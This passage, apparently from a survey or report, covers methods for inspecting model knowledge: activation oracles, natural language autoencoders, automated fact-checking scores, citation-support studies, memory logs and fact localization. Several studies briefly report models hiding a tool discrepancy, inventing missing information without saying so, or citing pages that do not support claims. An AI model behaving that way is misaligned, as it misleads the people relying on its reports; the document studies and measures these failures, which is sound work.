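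The lens output is mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. The basic lens also outputs only single tokens, so it can show "May" but not a full date. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of readout to longer phrases by deriving a direction from the text of each candidate phrase and comparing it with the activation.

Researchers can also use the lens to intervene. They measure how strongly a vector points towards each of two words, swap the two amounts and let the model continue. An inspector could swap "March" and "May" and see whether the age on Jane Doe's form changes, although the model might also use the month in a way that the swap doesn't affect. Hugging Face's *J-Space* discusses an experiment in which such an intervention disrupted a model's ability to report that a text was in Spanish and reason about that fact, but not its automatic processing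 of the language.

Anthropic developed the lens and invited an outside review. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* calls the lens an "imperfect approximation" that may not help in a particular investigation, but says it could become a standard tool for auditors.

### Questions to an activation oracle

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) make one in *Activation Oracles* by training a copy of the model under study. The oracle's prompt contains a question and placeholder tokens, and the software inserts the activations at the placeholders. The training questions have known answers. For instance, the activations may come from a conversation in which the assistant was told to discuss quantum mechanics, and the question asks what the assistant is talking about.

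Translating a model's internal activity into words is convenient, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracle's guesses are often wrong and that its output does not reliably show how confident it is. The oracle could identify made-up answers from a single activation, but prompting a model also worked well.

It is also hard to tell where an oracle's answer comes from. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual objection, called text inversion, that the oracle may just reconstruct the words near the activation. The oracle is also a copy of the model being inspected, so when asked for Jane Doe's birthday, it may take the date from its own weights. An inspector could check this by asking the same question with an activation from an unrelated text. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026)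 tried to reduce vagueness and false answers with better training data and activations from more layers. The new oracles were much more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

Training can even teach an oracle to miss something. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of the model Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained oracles on the activations of these copies. Training an oracle on the "leaf" model made it worse at finding "leaf". In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35 percent for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. The word was still detectable in the oracle's own activations, so the oracle had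 received the information even when its answer didn't include it.

An oracle trained on a model that always represents the same false fact might be worst at reporting that fact. An inspector could compare its answers with those of an oracle trained on a different version of the model.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, question whether the training is worth it. They stored 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with the text around it. Given a new activation, a language model searches for similar stored ones, guesses what their texts have in common, removes the corresponding direction and searches again. This method found more of the main concepts in two collections of texts than an activation oracle did. An inspector can also read the retrieved texts and judge whether they support the guess. However, the method depends on what is in the store, and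 it did badly on legislation until the store included legal documents.

### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle answers only the questions that someone thinks to ask, but a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026), and Chalnev independently developed a similar one.

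An NLA consists of two models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a short English description z. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a vector R(z). Training tries to make this vector match the original activation by minimising

L = average of |h − R(z)|²,

where every h has been scaled to length 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by trial and error: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with the smaller errors more likely.

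This loss does not require z to be true, or even to be in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a model would be processing at the end of a text. They then use a penalty to keep the verbalizer close to the style of those summaries.

### What a reconstruction score means

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

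FVE = 1 − L / V, with V = average of |h − h̄|²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If V is 0.5 and L is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7, which means that 30 percent of the error from always guessing the average remains.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions contain a lot of information that distinguishes one activation from another. But a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70 percent of the statements are true, or that the description includes 70 percent of the facts in the activation. If a birthday makes only a small difference to the vector, the verbalizer can leave it out while barely lowering the score.

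A reconstructor can also score fairly high without any description of what the model is doing. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave one only the last 12 tokens of the original text, and it scored 0.64.

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) asked Claude to write nonsense related to each text. They used these deliberately false descriptions for the initial training of an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, then continued with the normal procedure. The NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one first trained on normal descriptions. Claude judged only 0.7 percent of its claims plausible, against 7.6 percent for the normal one. These figures come from one small model and a fifth of the usual training documents, but they show that an NLA can score well even when its descriptions are almost entirely false.

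Training removed text that didn't help reconstruction. When Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every initial description, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. But false statements can survive training because they may still help identify the activation. For example, if a verbalizer describes every text about dogs as "a text about baking" and every text about baking as "a text about dogs", the reconstructor can learn the swap and rebuild both activations perfectly.

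The main objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) is that reconstruction only tests whether a description is sufficient to identify an activation. A description can pass that test and still give a false account of what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld prefer tests that intervene in the model. In an earlier experiment, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found an internal feature for Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the feature had not represented Texas, this test could have exposed the mistake.

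Šekrst and Geld also object to how Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents the method as turning Claude's "thoughts into text". They fear that a regulator could treat a description as testimony, or the lack of one as proof of innocence.

### How often the descriptions are wrong

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each NLA description into claims and compared them with the text that the model under study had processed. Between 76 and 93 percent of the claims contradicted the text or had no support in it.

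One of their examples is close to Jane Doe's case. The text gave the real name of the singer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description, from an NLA for a Qwen model, instead contained "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". It had the right topic, a person's real name, but every name was wrong.

The descriptions were still informative enough that a second model, given only a description, chose the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96 percent of the time. In Lek and colleagues' own training runs, the descriptions became more useful as reconstruction improved, but they also contained more unsupported claims.

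These error rates concern claims about the input text. If Jane Doe's birthday is stored in the weights and doesn't appear in the text, a description that includes it counts as unsupported even if the activation encodes that date. The rates therefore don't measure how often an NLA misreports a fact that the model has recalled, but they do give reason for caution about details such as a date of birth. Zhang and Turner report that claims by Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 were plausible 64 percent of the time for themes, 28 percent for named entities and 24 percent for details.

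### Replies to the criticism

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that some of the claims NLAs produce are false. They advise users to look for themes, to give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, and to confirm important findings by other methods. In their tests, recurring claims were more often true. Deleting true claims also damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this effect was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

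They also intervened on the model's activations. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description and changed the rhyming words to match. They then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In another experiment, they edited a description so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward, and the model chose odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld reply that such results establish a causal connection but leave open whether the activation holds a belief, an instruction or a tendency towards a certain output.

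Other evidence suggests that the descriptions do more than repeat nearby text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined activations from separate prompts, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". In four models, 80 to 87 percent of the descriptions of the combined vector named the expected word, which in this example is "queen". The figure was still 77 to 82 percent in cases where descriptions of the third word's activation alone ("woman" in this example) never named the expected word.

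NLA descriptions can also include facts learned in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. When they asked the model general questions, the descriptions sometimes mentioned the study, although the NLA's own training text didn't. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of this model, so its weights also contained information about the study.

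Two newer training methods reduce false claims. Lek and colleagues' Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy version of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, the share of unsupported claims fell from 77.8 to 60.8 percent, while the descriptions remained about as useful. Bazzani and Mossing instead rewarded true claims and penalized false ones briefly at the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

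### Reading the date before it appears

A translation could help the inspector find out whether a date for Jane Doe came from a web page or from the weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a similar case by giving Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and used it instead of the tool's result, and a separate analysis of the model's internal features supported this. If a search page gives Jane Doe's correct date and the assistant still writes the wrong one, the descriptions might likewise show the wrong date before the search result arrives.

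A translation might also expose a date that the model made up. Bazzani and Mossing ran Qwen3-8B on 62 office tasks that it could not complete because information was missing, and kept the cases where it invented the information without saying so. Some descriptions of the activations at the invented text contained phrases such as "mock license records". The test wrongly flagged only about 1 percent of descriptions from honest transcripts. But its results varied widely between training runs, so an inspector can't treat the absence of such a phrase as evidence that the date is genuine.

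Reading every token would take a lot of computation, because an NLA writes up to about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical for texts of more than about ten thousand tokens. An inspector would therefore concentrate on a few places, such as Jane Doe's name, the search result and the token just before the date. If the same date appeared in several descriptions, the inspector could change it in a description and use the reconstructor to turn that edit into a change to the activation. The inspector could then see whether the assistant wrote a different date.

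## The view that answers and their sources should be checked

A fifth group of researchers checks what the assistant writes, without examining the network's internals. On this view, it doesn't matter how a model stores Jane Doe's date of birth, as long as someone compares every date it gives with a reliable source. One answer can contain dozens of facts, so researchers have automated much of the checking.

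### From a biography to a score

Suppose that an assistant writes this short biography: "Jane Doe is a Canadian marine biologist who was born on 3 May 1980. She won the Hill Medal in 2015 and later directed the Harbour Institute. Her work is a lighthouse for young scientists." A checking program would take five steps:

1. Split the answer into single claims, with "she" and "her" replaced by the name. This gives six: her nationality, her profession, her date of birth, the medal, the institute and the lighthouse.
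2. Drop claims that nobody could check. The lighthouse is a figure of speech, so five claims remain.
3. Search for evidence on each claim.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim. Say that it supports the nationality, the profession and the medal, gives 5 March 1980 as the date of birth, and doesn't mention the institute.
5. Compute a score. Three of five claims have support, which makes 60 percent.

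Most of this procedure comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They chose single claims as the unit because 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Their score, which Zhao and colleagues used to test limited memory models, is

FActScore = average over all answers of (supported claims / all claims),

leaving out the answers in which a model declined to respond.

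Min and colleagues paid freelancers about $4 per biography to check model-written biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia. The freelancers found support for 42.5 percent of the claims from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, 58.3 percent of those from ChatGPT and 71.5 percent of those from the search-based assistant Perplexity. ChatGPT's score fell from 80 percent for the best-known people to 16 percent for the most obscure. Claims near the end of a biography were wrong more often than those near the beginning.

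The formula depends on three assumptions: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. The second is doubtful in Jane Doe's case, since a wrong birthday could do her more harm than a wrong medal. The score also measures whether the source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, so if Wikipedia wrongly gave 3 May as her birthday, that date would count as correct.

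### Claims that nobody can check

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) took the second step in *VERISCORE*, objecting that earlier methods extracted everything, including metaphors, advice and trivia such as "3.2 is a number". If the lighthouse counted as an unsupported claim, Jane Doe's biography would score 50 percent instead of 60.

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims about a single event or state. The model that extracts them reads each sentence with its neighbours so that it can replace pronouns with names. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google search query, and a language model judges the claim against the titles and excerpts of up to ten results. Human raters who compared the extracted claims with those of SAFE, an earlier method, preferred VeriScore's 93 percent of the time.

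Some statements are hard to split into smaller claims. Song and colleagues give the example of the statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. Splitting it would lose the connection that makes it worth checking. Researchers are still working on this problem. *TriQua* (2026), for instance, tries to reconcile small claims with their context.

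FActScore also has a loophole, because a model can score 100 percent by writing one safe sentence. VeriScore therefore combines precision P with recall R:

P = supported claims / all claims,

R = supported claims / K, but at most 1,

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R),

where K is the median number of claims in all the tested models' answers to questions of the same kind. If K is 10, Jane Doe's biography has P = 0.6 and R = 0.3, so F₁ is 0.4. An answer that says only that she is Canadian has P = 1 and R = 0.1, and its F₁ is 0.18.

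VeriScore puts contradicted and inconclusive claims into a single "unsupported" category, so a low score does not mean that most of the unsupported claims are false. When annotators judged 320 claims against search results, they found support for 55 percent, a contradiction for only 2.8 percent, and inconclusive evidence for the rest. VeriScore would treat Jane Doe's date and her post at the institute alike, but an inspector should keep them apart because the date needs correcting and the post needs further research.

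### Checking methods and scores in 2026

Newer work keeps the pipeline but uses different models and gives judges stricter instructions. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5 as the underlying model. *Dr.Credit* (2026) instructs the judge to split a claim into its factual parts, preserve every date and qualifier, and use only the supplied sources. The judge can accept a paraphrase as support, but not a plausible inference. For legal citations, *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) adds a check that any quoted words appear on the cited page, and warns the judge not to accept a page just because it covers the right area of law.

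These methods can score answers to any question. A benchmark fixes the questions in advance, which makes systems easier to compare, but the results depend heavily on the subject. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 93.7 percent of news questions correctly and GPT-5 85.0 percent. Both companies have since released newer models. But even large commercial models have done badly on the difficult questions of SimpleQA Verified when they answered from their weights alone.

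OpenAI's HealthBench also measures what an answer leaves out. Physicians wrote a list of criteria for each health question, with points for statements a good answer should contain and deductions for harmful ones. For example, telling a patient that antibiotics don't treat viral infections earns 7 points, and recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one loses 8. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 of these questions to Google in September 2026 and graded its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results. The overviews earned 54.2 percent of the available points for accuracy but 21.6 percent for completeness. Even on accuracy, they lost points mostly for missing content and seldom for false statements.

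No single figure can therefore represent a model's factual accuracy. Song and colleagues had already found that a model's score on biographies didn't necessarily match its score on other kinds of long answers.

### How a citation gets into an answer

An assistant that searches the web usually links its statements to pages. In a common design, the software numbers the retrieved passages before it copies them into the context window. The model writes a number after a sentence, and the software turns the number into a link. The model generates the number as it does any other token, so it can attach it to a sentence that the page doesn't support. A system can also write its answer before it looks for matching pages.

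Research assistants add more steps, because several models pass notes to one another before one of them writes the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces errors through such a system. In one case, a model invented a procedure and commands for adjusting computing capacity on a schedule, and cited a real page of official documentation that doesn't contain them. In another, unsupported statistics passed word for word from one model's notes into the final report, together with their citation. A checker would have had to open the cited page to find the mistake, because the report matched the notes.

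### How often the page supports the sentence

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, is one of the largest tests of news answers across countries. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery collected 7,583 overviews by entering trending searches over 40 days, and had a language model compare each claim with the cited pages. Agnoli and colleagues used a different model to make the same comparison for their health questions.

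| Test | Material | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | 2,709 news answers | May–June 2025 | 31% of answers had a significant sourcing problem |
| Xu and colleagues | 98,020 claims on trending topics | March–April 2026 | 11.0% of claims unsupported |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 12,175 cited statements on health | September 2026 | 52.9% of statements unsupported, or about 43% after correction |

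In the news test, the rate of sourcing problems varied widely between assistants. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, ChatGPT in 24 percent, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15 percent each. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini attributed its answer to a Radio France programme but linked to a video from a British newspaper that contained none of the information. The programme was satire, but Gemini presented it as fact.

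These figures may not describe ordinary use. The questions included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which probably made sourcing harder, and the judges worked for organisations with a stake in the result. The assistants have also changed since. Between the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, and this one, the share of answers in the BBC's sample with any significant issue had already fallen from 51 to 37 percent.

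The two tests of Google's overviews are more recent, but their results differ widely. Xu and colleagues sorted claims into finer categories, which show what "unsupported" covers. The cited pages didn't address 7.0 percent of the claims and contradicted 2.7 percent. For another 1.4 percent, the pages contradicted one another. One claim contradicted by its source was that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. The source described a flight around the Moon without entering orbit.

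Part of the gap probably comes from the questions, since long medical questions are harder than trending searches. Xu and colleagues also counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview supported it, whereas Agnoli and colleagues checked only the pages attached to that claim. If an overview attached the wrong page to Jane Doe's birthday but cited the right one elsewhere, the claim could pass Xu's test and fail Agnoli's.

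The judges differed too. Agnoli and colleagues checked 100 of their judge's verdicts by hand. People found 67 of these statements supported, but the judge had accepted only 51 of the 67. It had also accepted 3 of the 33 that people found unsupported. It therefore recognises supported statements 76.1 percent of the time and wrongly accepts 9.1 percent of the others. If p is the true share of supported statements, the judge should report

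0.761p + 0.091(1 − p).

Solving for p with the reported value of 0.471 gives 0.567, which matches Agnoli and colleagues' corrected estimate of 56.7 percent. The correction is based on only 100 statements, so the plausible range is 45 to 69 percent. Another 20.8 percent of all statements in the overviews were factual claims with no citation.

Even in the most favourable of these results, about one claim in nine lacks support, so an inspector can't accept a date just because a link follows it. Few users find such errors themselves. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links.

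More citations don't guarantee better answers. In the 2026 news test, GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8 percent of its responses and Gemini 3 Pro in 84.7 percent, but Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate. The test covered only six models, so it could have missed a moderate relationship between citing sources and accuracy. Agnoli and colleagues compared thousands of overviews and found practically no correlation between the share of supported statements and the physicians' scores. Overviews without any citations scored about as well as the rest, possibly because a citation can be correct even if the model didn't use the cited page.

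### What assistants store about their users

If Jane Doe is also a user of the assistant, its memory of earlier conversations may contain her birthday. This memory is another external store. Checking an answer against the web is little help in this case, because the relevant source is what Jane told the assistant.

*Memory-Orchestrated Semantic System (MOSS)* (Lacasse, Hatier and Baker, 2026) describes several designs for memory systems. Mem0, a memory product for developers, extracts facts from conversations and stores them in a knowledge graph and a searchable set of vectors. Zep also records the period in which each fact was valid, so it can keep a person's former employer without presenting it as the current one. OpenAI's Dreaming, whose third version appeared in June 2026, runs in the background and continually condenses past conversations into a user profile, which the software adds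 to every new conversation.

A profile of this kind can contain things the user never said. Suppose Jane mentions on 3 May that her birthday party is that evening, two months late. A model that summarises the conversation could conclude that she was born on 3 May. Jane can correct the mistake if the assistant shows her that entry. If the profile is hidden, she may discover the mistake only when the assistant congratulates her on the wrong day, and deleting a separate list of saved facts might not remove the error.

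Lacasse and colleagues say that users cannot inspect Dreaming's profile or take it elsewhere. They are describing a competitor's product, so an inspector should confirm this in the assistant's own settings and data export. They concede that a memory that needs no setup will suit most people better than theirs.

### A memory with a log

MOSS, their own system, keeps the original conversations as plain text and builds a database on top of them. The database divides the conversations into segments and stores a summary, the time, the people mentioned and the main concepts for each. When a user asks a question, the system takes four steps:

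1. A language model works out what kind of question it is, for example one about a date or a theme.
2. The model describes the search it wants, and a program translates this into SQL, the standard language for database queries.
3. The database runs the query without any help from a language model.
4. The model reads the results and either answers or tries a different search, up to fifteen times.

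For Jane's birthday, a simplified query might be

SELECT time, summary FROM segments WHERE person = 'Jane Doe' AND concept = 'birthday'.

The system logs every query, so an inspector can run this one again on the same database, get the same rows, and trace them to the original conversation about the party. Similarity search is harder to check because people can't read the vectors it compares.

The database grows with every conversation, so reproducing the exact results of an old query requires a copy of the database from that day. Even with that copy, a language model may turn the same question into a different query. A summary can also contain the same mistaken birthday as a hidden profile, so people still need to read the source.

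A log shows which rows reached the model, but the model could still have taken a date in its answer from its weights. Lacasse and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that one can always use logs and queries to answer the question "why did the agent say this?"

The evidence for MOSS comes from one user, a scholar who has worked with it since May 2025. By June 2026 it held 110,183 segments and a catalogue of 163,494 files, and it had survived moves between several models and servers. This shows that one person can run such a memory for a year. Lacasse and colleagues haven't yet compared its accuracy with that of other systems.

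A log doesn't show whether a stored fact is true. *Plant Memory* (Raj, 2026) addresses this in a system for factory repair records. The system stores each fact with a confidence score, the exact words it came from, and a status of proposed, verified or rejected. An AI agent can propose facts, but only a person can verify them. Raj has tested the system only on artificial data. If her birthday were labeled "proposed", though, Jane would know that the assistant had inferred the date and that nobody had confirmed it.

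### The case for checking, and its limits

The strength of this view is that checking requires no access to the model's internals. Like materialization, it works on commercial assistants whose weights are secret, and an outsider can use the same procedure after the company replaces the model. It also works the same way whether Jane Doe's wrong date came from the weights, a web page or a memory file, because the claim is the same in each case. Of the five things an inspector needs, the one checking supplies most directly is the test of whether an item is true.

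Automatic checkers make mistakes at every step. In 100 overviews that Xu and colleagues examined by hand, their program extracted almost no false claims but missed about one fact in six, which later steps could not check. Average scores hide mistakes because wrong verdicts in opposite directions can cancel out. Min and colleagues' automatic version of FActScore estimated a model's overall score with an error of less than 2 percent, but that accuracy does not carry over to the verdict on a single fact, such as someone's birthday.

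General questions to a judge can also miss specific errors. In the health test, 93.4 percent of the overviews graded on a general criterion passed as free of factual errors. Where physicians had named a particular false or harmful claim to check for, 22.2 percent of overviews contained such a claim, as did 28 percent of those that had passed the general check. An inspector should therefore ask the judge about Jane Doe's date of birth rather than whether her biography is accurate.

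Checking also covers only what the assistant states. If the assistant only enters Jane's age on a form, a program that looks for sentences to verify may find none. The inspector would have to treat the completed form as a claim and work back to the date. Checking also misses any fact that the model has learned but hasn't yet mentioned.

Checking answers also takes time and computation. SAFE, the method that VeriScore improved on, took 35 minutes to process 100 claims one after another with GPT-4. Running checks in parallel shortens this, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) presents a faster version of VeriScore, but a company that checks every answer before showing it still uses more computation and makes users wait longer. A company that checks only a sample will let some wrong dates through.

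A checker that catches a wrong date can block or correct that answer, but it doesn't change the model. The model may give the same date in the next conversation, or a different one, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. The company therefore has to keep the checker running for as long as people use the assistant.

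## Whether a fact has a location in the network

Before a developer can delete Jane Doe's date of birth from a model's weights, someone has to find out how the weights encode it. The model may store the date in one place, such as a few units in one layer, or in several places that can each produce it. It may also have no separate copy and reconstruct the date from weights that it uses for other facts too, as the two-weight network does with Anna's and Ben's months.

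Most researchers agree that the feed-forward blocks matter for storing facts. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes the probing and editing studies as strong evidence that these blocks store facts. It also cites findings that, as the number of facts grows, trained models store them at the best rate per weight that theory allows. This rate rules out unlimited copying, but a model could still hold two or three copies of each fact. Researchers disagree about how a single fact is laid out within these blocks and across layers.

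### Three people in two dimensions

Anna's and Ben's patterns can be orthogonal in a two-dimensional space, but a pattern for a third person, Carla, can't be orthogonal to both. A network can still represent all three people if their directions overlap. This is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) defines as representing more features than there are dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that has its own direction in the activations, such as the presence of Anna's name.

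In the very small networks that the paper studies, features settle into regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons. A triangle would give

Anna = (1, 0), Ben = (−0.5, 0.87), Carla = (−0.5, −0.87).

The network detects a person by multiplying the current vector term by term with that person's direction, adding up the products and replacing a negative sum with zero. For a text about Anna alone, the sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, and the overlap causes no error. For a text about Anna and Ben, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for Anna and Ben are only 0.5 each. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes the same trade-off, in which suppressing small interference also shrinks the values that should be kept.

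Suppose an engineer removes Anna by setting the first number of every vector to zero. Anna's reading falls to 0, as intended. But Ben's vector becomes (0, 0.87), which lowers his reading from 1 to 0.75. Carla's reading also falls from 1 to 0.75.

In a large layer, the damage to any one feature is much smaller. If vectors have 4,096 numbers, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64, and erasing one lowers the reading for the other by about 1/4,096. But with a million features, these losses add up to the equivalent of about 244 whole features. Related people probably have directions that overlap more, so erasing Jane Doe's would weaken her sister's more than a stranger's. Superposition predicts that removing one fact slightly damages very many others and does the most harm to similar ones. An inspector who checks only a handful of unrelated facts could easily miss this damage.

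The prediction comes from toy networks, and *Toy Models of Superposition* warns that it is unclear how far its results apply to real ones.

### One unit for one person

Some recent evidence points instead to single units. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for units that respond to one particular person or place. For each of 200 well-known names, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and ranked all feed-forward units by how strongly and consistently each responded at the end of the name. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top unit was in the first six layers for 99 percent of the names. In the examples they tested, the top unit usually stayed the same when the name was misspelled, written as an acronym or given in another language.

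They then multiplied the activation of Barack Obama's unit by −3. The model's score on facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score on facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. Across all 200 names, 131 units had this kind of selective effect.

Yona and colleagues also tested the effect of activating a unit. They replaced the name in a question with "X", set the vector there to an average over many names, and switched on the original person's unit. The right answer was among the model's five most probable next words for 63.3 percent of 109 questions that it could answer with the name present, compared with 1.8 percent when they switched on the wrong person's unit. The method chose the best strength for each name separately, which inflates the result.

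These units locate a person rather than a particular fact about them. Suppressing Jane Doe's unit would make both her job and her birthday harder to recall. A single unit ranked first for both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. Yona and colleagues therefore describe the units as access points to facts distributed elsewhere in the network. The causal effects were weaker in most of the other models they tried, and all 200 names are far better known than Jane Doe's.

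### Where tracing points and where editing works

ROME succeeded in editing facts at the layers that causal tracing had identified, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there. But they had compared averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing results for each fact separately. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly and used ROME to replace each one at nine layers in turn. Many of the facts traced to layers outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit.

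Edits did not work best in the layers with the strongest tracing effect for a given fact, as they should if a trace shows where to edit. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

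One reason for caution is that ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore also tried MEMIT and ordinary further training, as well as tasks such as erasing or reinforcing a fact. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2 percentage points. The erasure result matters most for Jane Doe, because it means a trace of her date would be a poor guide to which layer to delete it from.

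Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers supply. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

A successful edit is also weak evidence that the model stores anything at the edited place, because an edit can control an output from places that have no special connection with it. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in general, not single facts, in a model with 1,024 attention heads. They picked the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. A simple intervention on these heads made the model more truthful, while the same intervention on random heads mostly didn't. But when they used training to find the best possible intervention for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the chosen one. Of 24 random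 heads tested one at a time, five worked as well as retraining the whole model.

### Backup routes and counterweights

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the layers that a model needs to recall a fact. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed the vector for Merkel's name through only some of the layers and used vectors from a prompt about Bill Gates at the skipped layers. If the model still answered "German", it could do without the skipped layers. They searched until they found a set from which no layer could be dropped.

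They did this for 2,000 facts in each of two models with 8 billion parameters. Most facts needed several layers, and in Qwen3 8B, 79 percent of the routes skipped at least one layer in between. When the search could also use later layers, it found a different working route for about 80 percent of the facts in both models. So an engineer who blocks the main route to Jane Doe's date might leave another one open. Hochman and colleagues don't know whether models use these alternatives when nobody interferes. They explain the mismatch between tracing and editing by suggesting that an edit can succeed at any stage that recall has to pass through, wherever the model stores the fact.

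Experiments that switch components off also provide evidence for redundancy. In McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues' *The Hydra Effect* (2023), disabling one attention layer during factual recall caused another layer to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such self-repair in several models, although it was imperfect and noisy.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair occurs because some later components always lower the score of the answer that an earlier one supports. Suppose an early unit adds 6 points to the score of the right answer, and a later unit subtracts 2 in response. If a researcher switches off the early unit, the later unit's subtraction also disappears, so the total falls by 4 instead of 6. The smaller drop makes it look as if a backup copy has taken over, although none has.

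To test this, they weakened the main signal in steps while four models judged statements true or false. A backup that started only after a loss would contribute nothing new until some threshold and then jump. Instead, the contribution E of a later component typically followed a straight line,

E = a + γλ,

where λ is 1 for the normal signal and 0 when the signal is gone, and a and γ are fixed numbers for each component. In the example, a is 0 and γ is −2. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the main signal. This is one narrow task, but it means that compensation alone doesn't prove that a second copy exists. Hochman and colleagues' routes are better evidence, because those layers actually produce the answer.

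A model may also use different weights for the same fact depending on how someone asks. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) searched for small sets of units and attention heads that a model needs for one fact in one question format. In a test on countries' official languages, switching off such a set lowered accuracy on that fact in that format by 29 to 89 percent. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8 percent. They point out that these sets are not interchangeable copies, and they haven't counted how many sets could support one fact.

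Written reasoning seems to draw on several sets. In a test on landmarks, switching off a format's own set lowered accuracy by 20 to 72 percent for direct answers, but by only 12 to 30 percent when the model reasoned first. An inspector who finds that an assistant no longer answers "When was Jane Doe born?" should therefore also try multiple-choice questions, forms and step-by-step reasoning.

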